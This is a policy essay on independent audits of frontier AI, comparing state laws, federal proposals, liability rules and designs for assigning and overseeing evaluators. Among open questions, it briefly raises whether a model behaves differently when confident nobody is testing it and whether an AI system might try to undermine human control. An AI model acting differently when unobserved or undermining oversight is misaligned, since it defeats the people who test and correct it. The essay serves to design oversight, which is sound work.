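The document leaves out tests of safeguards, AI agents and models' propensities (how they tend to behave), as well as "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. An audit of catastrophic risk would need nearly all of these. Some guidance already exists, and the document refers readers to work by METR and others on testing agents and by RAND on uplift, but the network has not yet agreed on best practice for the omitted topics.

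For some questions, no validated method exists:

- how a model will behave when it is confident that nobody is testing it
- whether an AI agent will act safely throughout a long and unfamiliar task
- how years of using AI affect people's thinking, work and relationships
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to say when they have no reliable method for answering a question, and would introduce legal duties only as methods mature. California's AB 1405 partly meets the first aim by requiring registered auditors to report anything within the audit's scope that they didn't assess, and to explain the basis for any claim that their procedures are valid.

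### Auditing before the standards are ready

According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), the CCIA, a technology trade group, has argued that no credible system of independent AI audits exists yet. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which were not written for frontier AI. Brown, who sells AI audits, told Fathom that the field is "still the Wild West".

The objection is strong against any audit that declares a model safe, but much weaker against the audit that Illinois requires, because an auditor doesn't need new science to check whether a company reported an incident within 72 hours or followed its own release procedure. Financial auditing also became compulsory before it had mature standards. American securities laws date from 1933 and 1934, and many of today's rules on auditors followed the Enron scandal almost 70 years later. That history supports starting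 early, but it also shows how long bad practices can last.

Others worry that there are too few auditors. Illinois state representative Daniel Didech replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. He is probably right about Illinois, where the law covers only a few very large companies. The two assessments a year under the federal proposals would be harder to staff. If lawmakers required audits of every company that uses AI for important decisions, the shortage would be severe.

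Cost is a minor problem for large developers. Brundage and colleagues put a basic audit at $300,000 to $600,000, which is at most 0.12% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois covers. State fees may be a bigger problem for auditors. California officials estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 100 registered auditors split that cost equally through fees, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which could exclude small non-profits. The final law limits fees to the state's reasonable costs but doesn't require fees to cover them all, so California could charge small auditors less.

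Computing costs may also make evaluators dependent on the companies they assess. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, notes that the Hugging Face investigators relied on free access to OpenAI's models. SB 813 says IVOs should have no "operational" dependence on the company they assess. California's agency will have to decide whether an IVO that can't afford its own tokens meets that criterion.

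### Legal protection for verified companies

Later versions of SB 813 omitted the bill's most controversial part, legal protection for developers of certified models. In March 2025 the bill offered these developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by the models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Another early version told courts to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

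Supporters of legal protection reasonably argue that verification costs money, so a voluntary scheme needs to offer developers something in return. But an injured person rarely has access to a developer's internal records, so even a presumption in the developer's favour that the law allows them to challenge may be very hard to overcome. If the developer also chose and paid the evaluator, it could in effect buy its legal defence from the most lenient evaluator.

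California's final wording is a good compromise because it makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case. A careful company can show a court what it did, and the other side can show what the auditor missed. Connecticut's "evidentiary support" may be similar or more generous, depending on how courts apply it.

An audit can also hurt the company that paid for it. Cooley warns clients that audit findings could be used as evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and advises them to consider how legal privilege (the right to keep some legal communications secret) affects the process. Companies may therefore press auditors to describe problems as vaguely as possible.

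Evaluators want protection from liability too. Fathom reports that nobody knows who would be liable if an approved AI system later caused harm, which discourages firms from entering the field. The Great American AI Act draft would let people sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct. That seems too generous, because it would protect careless evaluators. A law could instead protect evaluators that followed a recognised method and disclosed its limits.

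### State laws and a federal law

California, New York and Illinois have passed "substantially harmonized" laws on frontier models that together amount to a national standard in practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These laws differ less than Levi and colleagues suggest when they describe the state laws as a patchwork. Developers would still understandably prefer one set of rules, and the Great American AI Act draft would override some state laws on AI.

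Pritzker said when he signed SB 315 that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reports. If Congress passes such a law, developers can comply with the Illinois law by following the federal one, as long as it requires audits that are at least substantially equivalent. This avoids duplication better than cancelling state laws would, because the Illinois requirement would remain until something comparable replaced it. Congress could still override that requirement with a weaker law.

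### Catastrophes and common harms

The federal proposals and the Illinois law concern catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues object that this lets developers' priorities shape the whole field, while more common harms get less attention. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress, under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

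Such a threshold can exclude serious harms. Under the Illinois definition, if a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, the deaths would not count as a catastrophic risk, because they didn't result from a single incident or from any of the listed kinds of behaviour. An AI system that wrongly cut off thousands of people's benefits wouldn't count either.

There is still a good case for starting with catastrophes. Courts and regulators can respond to a faulty hiring system after the first complaints, but they can't undo an irreversible event. Other laws also cover many common harms. However, states may write their criteria for IVOs around frontier laboratories, and universities and firms may then train evaluators only for that work. California can avoid this because SB 813 applies to every kind of AI system. The law requires the working groups that help write the criteria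 to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it does not require anyone from medicine, employment or education. California's agency should include experts from those fields too.

### Insurers and buyers

Companies may also seek evaluation because a customer or insurer insists on it. Fathom reports that businesses spent $37 billion on AI in 2025 and that those it interviewed want independent evidence that the products work. Ordinary goods have a comparable market. Many buyers won't stock an electrical appliance without a safety mark from a laboratory such as UL, and the worldwide testing and certification industry is worth more than $400 billion.

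Buyers have an advantage over legislators because they can ask whether a system works for their own use. A hospital can require a supplier to show that a diagnostic assistant works for its patients, whereas a frontier audit would examine only the underlying model. But the hospital can't give an evaluator the developer's training records, and a small customer has little power to demand them. Large buyers and groups of buyers are more likely to get them.

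Governments are among the largest buyers, so a state could create demand for evaluators without regulating private sales by requiring an IVO report from anyone who wants to sell it a high-risk AI system. SB 813 doesn't do this. An earlier version would have created a commission to give technical advice to state agencies that buy AI, but the final law left it out.

Insurers could offer lower premiums to companies whose AI systems pass an evaluation. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for insurance, and its insurer offers 10% off if the hospital's AI assistant has passed. The $20,000 saving wouldn't cover a $100,000 evaluation, but ten hospitals using the same product in similar ways would together save $200,000, twice the cost of the evaluation. Insurance is therefore more likely to create demand for tests of widely used products than of custom systems.

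For now, insurers have little basis for setting such discounts, because they don't know which evaluations predict fewer claims. They also lack the information to price cover for evaluators. Brown wants specialist insurance for AI auditors, since general professional policies were not designed for this work. Designation could help by giving insurers a list of evaluators that meet a known standard, but insurers would still need several years of claims data to find out whether verified systems cause less harm.

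## Dividing the work and acting on findings

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed this argument in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report but couldn't require it to, and no outside body had the job of deciding whether Anthropic had done enough.

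Laws on licensing and audits determine who may evaluate a company and how often. Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable, hear the company's objections, and order a remedy if the company does nothing.

### Who should do what

| Function | Who could do it | Who should stay out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting acceptable risk | Legislators, with standards bodies turning their decisions into criteria | Evaluators and developers |
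| Writing tests | Government institutes, specialist evaluators, universities and sometimes developers | Nobody, provided that others can check the tests |
| Testing | Evaluators | The body that inspects evaluators |
| Checking the testers | An oversight body that grants and withdraws approval | Evaluators and developers |
| Settling disputes | An arbitrator for access, and independent experts for technical findings | The original evaluator and the company |
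| Ordering a remedy | A regulator or court | Evaluators |

This division mostly follows Kalkar and colleagues, who want regulators and courts to treat findings as "evidence, not verdicts". An evaluator that could ban a model would face much more pressure from the company than one that can only report, and might hesitate to report a doubtful result. One mistaken test could also take a product off the market before anyone else had looked at the evidence.

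Evaluators shouldn't set the limits they test against either, because they could quietly move a limit when a result was awkward. The American order on hacking ability lets the National Security Agency both set the limits and test against them. The Federation of American Scientists article on that order argues instead for the approach of FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, in which outsiders assess a product and agencies decide whether to authorise it.

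The body that approves evaluators shouldn't also evaluate models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, would have CAISI both test models and certify private assessors. Those assessors might be reluctant to contradict CAISI's results, since CAISI could withdraw their certificates. Nobody would inspect CAISI's own tests, either. Congress could avoid this by having another body certify the assessors.

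Writing tests and running them are harder to separate. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out that evaluators may need to know a lot about how a test was developed to interpret its results, and that they have to adapt some tests to each model. The memo recommends choosing who writes each test by criteria such as expertise, secrecy, urgency and conflicts of interest. An institute is well placed to write tests that draw on classified facts about weapons, though much of the work on biological tests needs no security clearance. A developer may be the only organisation with enough access to write some tests, but it gains from making them easy. One team can reasonably write and run a test if another team can repeat it.

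Separating all these functions would be expensive. Kalkar and colleagues' scheme needs an oversight body, a fund administrator, organisations that certify individual evaluators and institutions that validate methods, and most of these don't exist or lack the mandate. A small field can't staff them all at once. It should probably begin by taking the choice of evaluator away from the company and having someone inspect evaluators' work, because failures in these two areas did the most damage in credit rating and financial auditing.

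### Four designs compared

| | Disclosed contracts | Licensed verifiers | Neutral assignment | Research network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | An independent body | Researchers choose their own projects |
| Who sets the standard | Mostly the developer | A public agency | Legislators and standards bodies | Each research group |
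| Who checks the evaluator | Readers, using the published terms | The agency | A separate oversight body | Other researchers |
| Access to private information | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the law or licence requires | Whatever the approved plan needs, with arbitration | Very little |
| Who can order a remedy | The developer | The agency or a court | A regulator or court | Nobody in the network |
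| What government institutes do | Test the same models separately | Write standards, and perhaps license verifiers | Supply secret tests and validate methods | Fund research and share tools |

Disclosed contracts are closest to current practice, in which Anthropic chooses its evaluators and METR publishes the results of its own assessments. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms, so that a company can't look for an evaluator willing to accept weaker ones. But when Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Disclosure helps readers recognise a weak evaluation, but it doesn't improve the evaluation.

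Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the licensed design, in which a government decides what outcomes count as safe and licensed organisations compete to check whether AI systems achieve them. Competition could lead to better tests, but also to more lenient ones if developers choose the verifier. Fathom, which promotes this design, concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory. It would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for other harms to people and property.

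When a neutral body assigns evaluators, they are no longer rewarded for leniency. Kalkar and colleagues would even keep findings from the fund administrator that hires and pays evaluators, because knowing the results might affect its impartiality. The main danger of neutral assignment is that it concentrates power. If the industry or a political faction gained influence over the assigning body, it could compromise every developer's evaluations, whereas a developer that chooses its own evaluators badly compromises only its own.

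A research network would have the widest variety of people and questions. Thurnherr and colleagues expect that grants to independent groups would encourage replication and experimental methods but provide less quality control and public accountability. Small groups would also need shared tools, which might come from the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), which two of Kalkar's co-authors organise. FRAME provides common methods and infrastructure for studying what happens when people use AI in ordinary conditions.

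Government institutes' knowledge of threats would be useful in all four designs. Their role would be most awkward under licensing, where an institute might have to choose between testing models and judging other testers. It would be simplest under neutral assignment, where an institute could take the classified work and leave the rest to others.

These designs can coexist. A neutral body could assign evaluators to the few companies whose models might cause a catastrophe, and a research network could test the much larger number of products that might cause more ordinary harms.

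### From a finding to a correction

Most disputes about findings are easier to settle if the evaluator commits to a method in advance. Kalkar and colleagues want a written plan before testing starts, and a report that separates the planned tests from anything the evaluator explored later. An evaluator who tried 50 scenarios and reported the worst three would then have to disclose that.

Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in the draft and supply context the evaluator had missed. They would record the company's comments so that readers could see its objections and the evaluator's replies. This is much safer than giving the company a private right of approval, which would let it remove criticism without readers knowing.

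After the final report, the company would either fix the problem or explain why it disputes the finding. The evaluator would test any fix and check whether it had caused new faults. For example, after a company stops its chatbot from discussing methods of suicide, the chatbot might refuse to talk to suicidal people at all.

Kalkar and colleagues propose sending technical findings that the company disputes to a panel of approved evaluators who had no part in the original work. They base this on the power of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to require an expert review of a firm at the firm's expense. Any findings still unresolved would stay on the record. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body run a public website listing each company's safety policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. The website could also list unresolved findings.

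Evaluators also need a way to report that they couldn't reach a conclusion. Suppose an evaluator has ten questions and the company withholds the records needed for three. The evaluator finds no problem on six and a serious problem on one. If the report counted only those seven questions, the company would appear to have a pass rate of 86%. Kalkar and colleagues would have the report list what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess.

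That third category will deter companies from withholding records only if it has consequences. Some options in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would let an agency act against a developer whose evaluator lacked the time or access for a sound evaluation. This is a good idea, but the agency should treat a company that refused to share its records differently from one that never had them.

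### Who reads the report

Kalkar and colleagues propose five levels of reporting:

- The company and the oversight body receive the full report, including confidential evidence. A regulator or court also receives it if the company needs to correct something.
- Arbitrators and expert panels see only the parts that concern their dispute.
- If a developer and a business customer have both supplied records, each receives the findings about its own system, without the other's secrets.
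- Standards bodies, researchers who validate methods, and policymakers receive anonymous patterns from many evaluations.
- The public receives a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations.

Under this system, someone with no commercial interest would always see the evidence behind a redaction. That would improve on the Illinois law, which lets the company withhold material even from state officials, but the public would still have to trust a short statement.

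In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this kind of trust is premature. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, doubts that evaluators can yet "verify" safety. Companies rarely make standardised claims that anyone could prove false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If evaluators reach their conclusions by private judgement, other researchers can't develop better standards by criticising them.

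The objection is persuasive for questions such as how fast AI is accelerating research, where METR had to leave out most of its best evidence. It is weaker for questions with an accepted test, such as whether a company reported an incident on time. Public reports should therefore give the most detail where methods are least settled, except for details that would help an attacker.

Anthropic partly agrees. Under its framework, people should be able to use public information to follow most of the reasoning in a developer's risk report and reach a similar conclusion about the overall risk. Evaluators would generally be free to publish, including complaints about how the developer treated them, but they would have to protect "confidential intellectual property", which is broad enough to cover much useful evidence. An oversight body that had read the full report could decide whether a particular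 redaction was necessary.

### Can an adverse finding block a release?

The three main federal proposals of June 2026 give different answers.

| Proposal | What could trigger action | Who decides | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI's evaluation before release | The developer | A public recommendation to change the model or its safeguards |
| Great American AI Act draft | A breach or imminent threat reported by a licensed evaluator | A court, at the request of the US attorney general or those of participating states | An injunction, meaning a court order to stop |
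| Anthropic's framework | A finding of significant catastrophic risk, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | An agency or, in one version, a court | A ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on existing ones |

OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory for the most capable models once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

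The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that such a requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. A deadline is a fair protection against endless delay, but this one would let a government defeat the law by underfunding CAISI. Congress could instead have an approved private evaluator take over if CAISI runs out of time.

The blueprint does create some pressure on developers to have their systems evaluated, because federal agencies couldn't use frontier systems without a recognised evaluation. But OpenAI doesn't say that a system would have to do well in the evaluation. Fathom also criticises OpenAI for letting developers hire their own auditors. That is true of the annual compliance audits, but the blueprint also calls for periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISI has certified.

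Anthropic presents its enforcement measures as options and says policymakers could start with lighter ones. It suggests several protections against abuse of power, such as requiring the agency to go to court and barring it from acting on its own assessment of risk. This last rule would make it harder for a president to punish a disfavoured company, but it would also make the agency dependent on the evaluator. If a lenient evaluator found no serious risk, the agency could act only by showing that the evaluation was incomplete, or that the evaluator was unqualified, was biased, or had too little time or access.

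The later Anthropic draft bill that Kalkar and colleagues cite seems narrower, because it requires an "imminent" catastrophic risk. Evaluators can seldom show before a release that a danger is imminent, so the condition might make the power nearly useless for acting on their findings.

None of these proposals is law, but the US government has ordered two Anthropic models suspended, according to ACA's *U.S. Government Orders Suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The real choice may therefore be whether to block models with or without clear rules.

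Automatically blocking the release of any model that fails a test would be a mistake because tests can be wrong. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 models are too dangerous to release, and that a test catches 90% of these but also fails 10% of safe models. It will correctly fail 45 models and wrongly fail 95, so only about a third of the models that fail will be dangerous. If a second team repeats the test on the failed models and its errors are independent of the first team's, about 80% of those that fail twice will be dangerous, though the second test will wrongly clear four or five dangerous models. A short compulsory pause after the first failure, followed by a repeat test and a regulator's decision, would therefore be much better than an immediate ban or a recommendation alone.

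### An update that makes a chatbot worse

A hypothetical example shows how the four designs might handle a more ordinary harm. A chatbot has 50 million weekly users, and 50,000 of them tell it about suicidal thoughts. The chatbot used to encourage 80% of these people to contact someone who could help. An update intended to make it friendlier reduces this to 60%, so about 10,000 fewer people receive that encouragement each week.

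The timings below are based on assumed durations. Complaints take two weeks to form a pattern. An evaluation using the company's logs takes four weeks, and the company then has two weeks to respond. Arranging a contract takes two weeks, and assigning an evaluator and agreeing on access takes three. Licensed verifiers can start at once because their rules require the company to report updates. A research group with a ready-made test needs only one week and doesn't wait for a response.

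| Design | Who notices first | Who gets the logs | Time until publication | Who learns the result | Who can order a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed contracts | The company's staff | An evaluator, if the company agrees | 10 weeks | The company, then the public after any redactions | The company's managers |
| Licensed verifiers | The verifier | The verifier, as its licence provides | 6 weeks | The company and agency in full, and the public in summary | A court or agency, if the law covers this harm |
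| Neutral assignment | Users who complain to the oversight body | The assigned evaluator, after arbitration if necessary | 11 weeks | The company and oversight body in full, and the public in summary | A regulator or court with power over this harm |
| Research network | Users and researchers | Nobody, apart from conversations that users donate | 3 weeks | Everyone at once | Nobody in the network |

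If the company changed nothing until publication, it would miss about 30,000 chances to encourage someone to seek help during the research network's three weeks, and about 110,000 during neutral assignment's 11 weeks.

The researchers wouldn't need many conversations to detect the change. With 100 simulated users for each version, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 percentage points, so a 20-point fall would stand out. But if the company had withdrawn the old version, researchers could make the comparison only if they had already tested it. A network would therefore have to test popular chatbots regularly, and it still couldn't tell how many real users the update had affected.

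Under disclosed contracts, the company could fix the problem faster than anyone else, by restoring the old version the day its staff noticed. Whether they notice depends on what they measure. If the friendlier version kept people talking longer, the company might count the update as a success. The evaluators now inside OpenAI and Anthropic probably wouldn't notice either, because most of them are looking for other dangers.

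The licensed verifier's six-week timeline depends on whether the update counts as reportable. If the company could treat it as too minor to report, the problem might last until the next review, which could be a year away. Neutral assignment is slow here only because the work begins after the complaints. A body that assigned an evaluator to each popular chatbot in advance and required companies to report updates could also publish in six weeks. If the company resisted, that body would have an advantage because an arbitrator could order the company to hand over the logs.

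None of the three federal proposals would let the government order a change in this case, because all three concern catastrophic risks. Brundage and colleagues include facilitating self-harm among the risks auditors should examine, but their auditors couldn't order a change either. A consumer or health regulator would need that power.

The best response would combine the research network's speed with an assigned evaluator's access. Researchers would publish a warning after three weeks, and the assigned evaluator would use the logs to find out how many people the update had affected. Meanwhile, the regulator could order the company to restore the previous version. Restoring it would usually cost the company much less than delaying a launch, unless the update had also fixed a serious security flaw.
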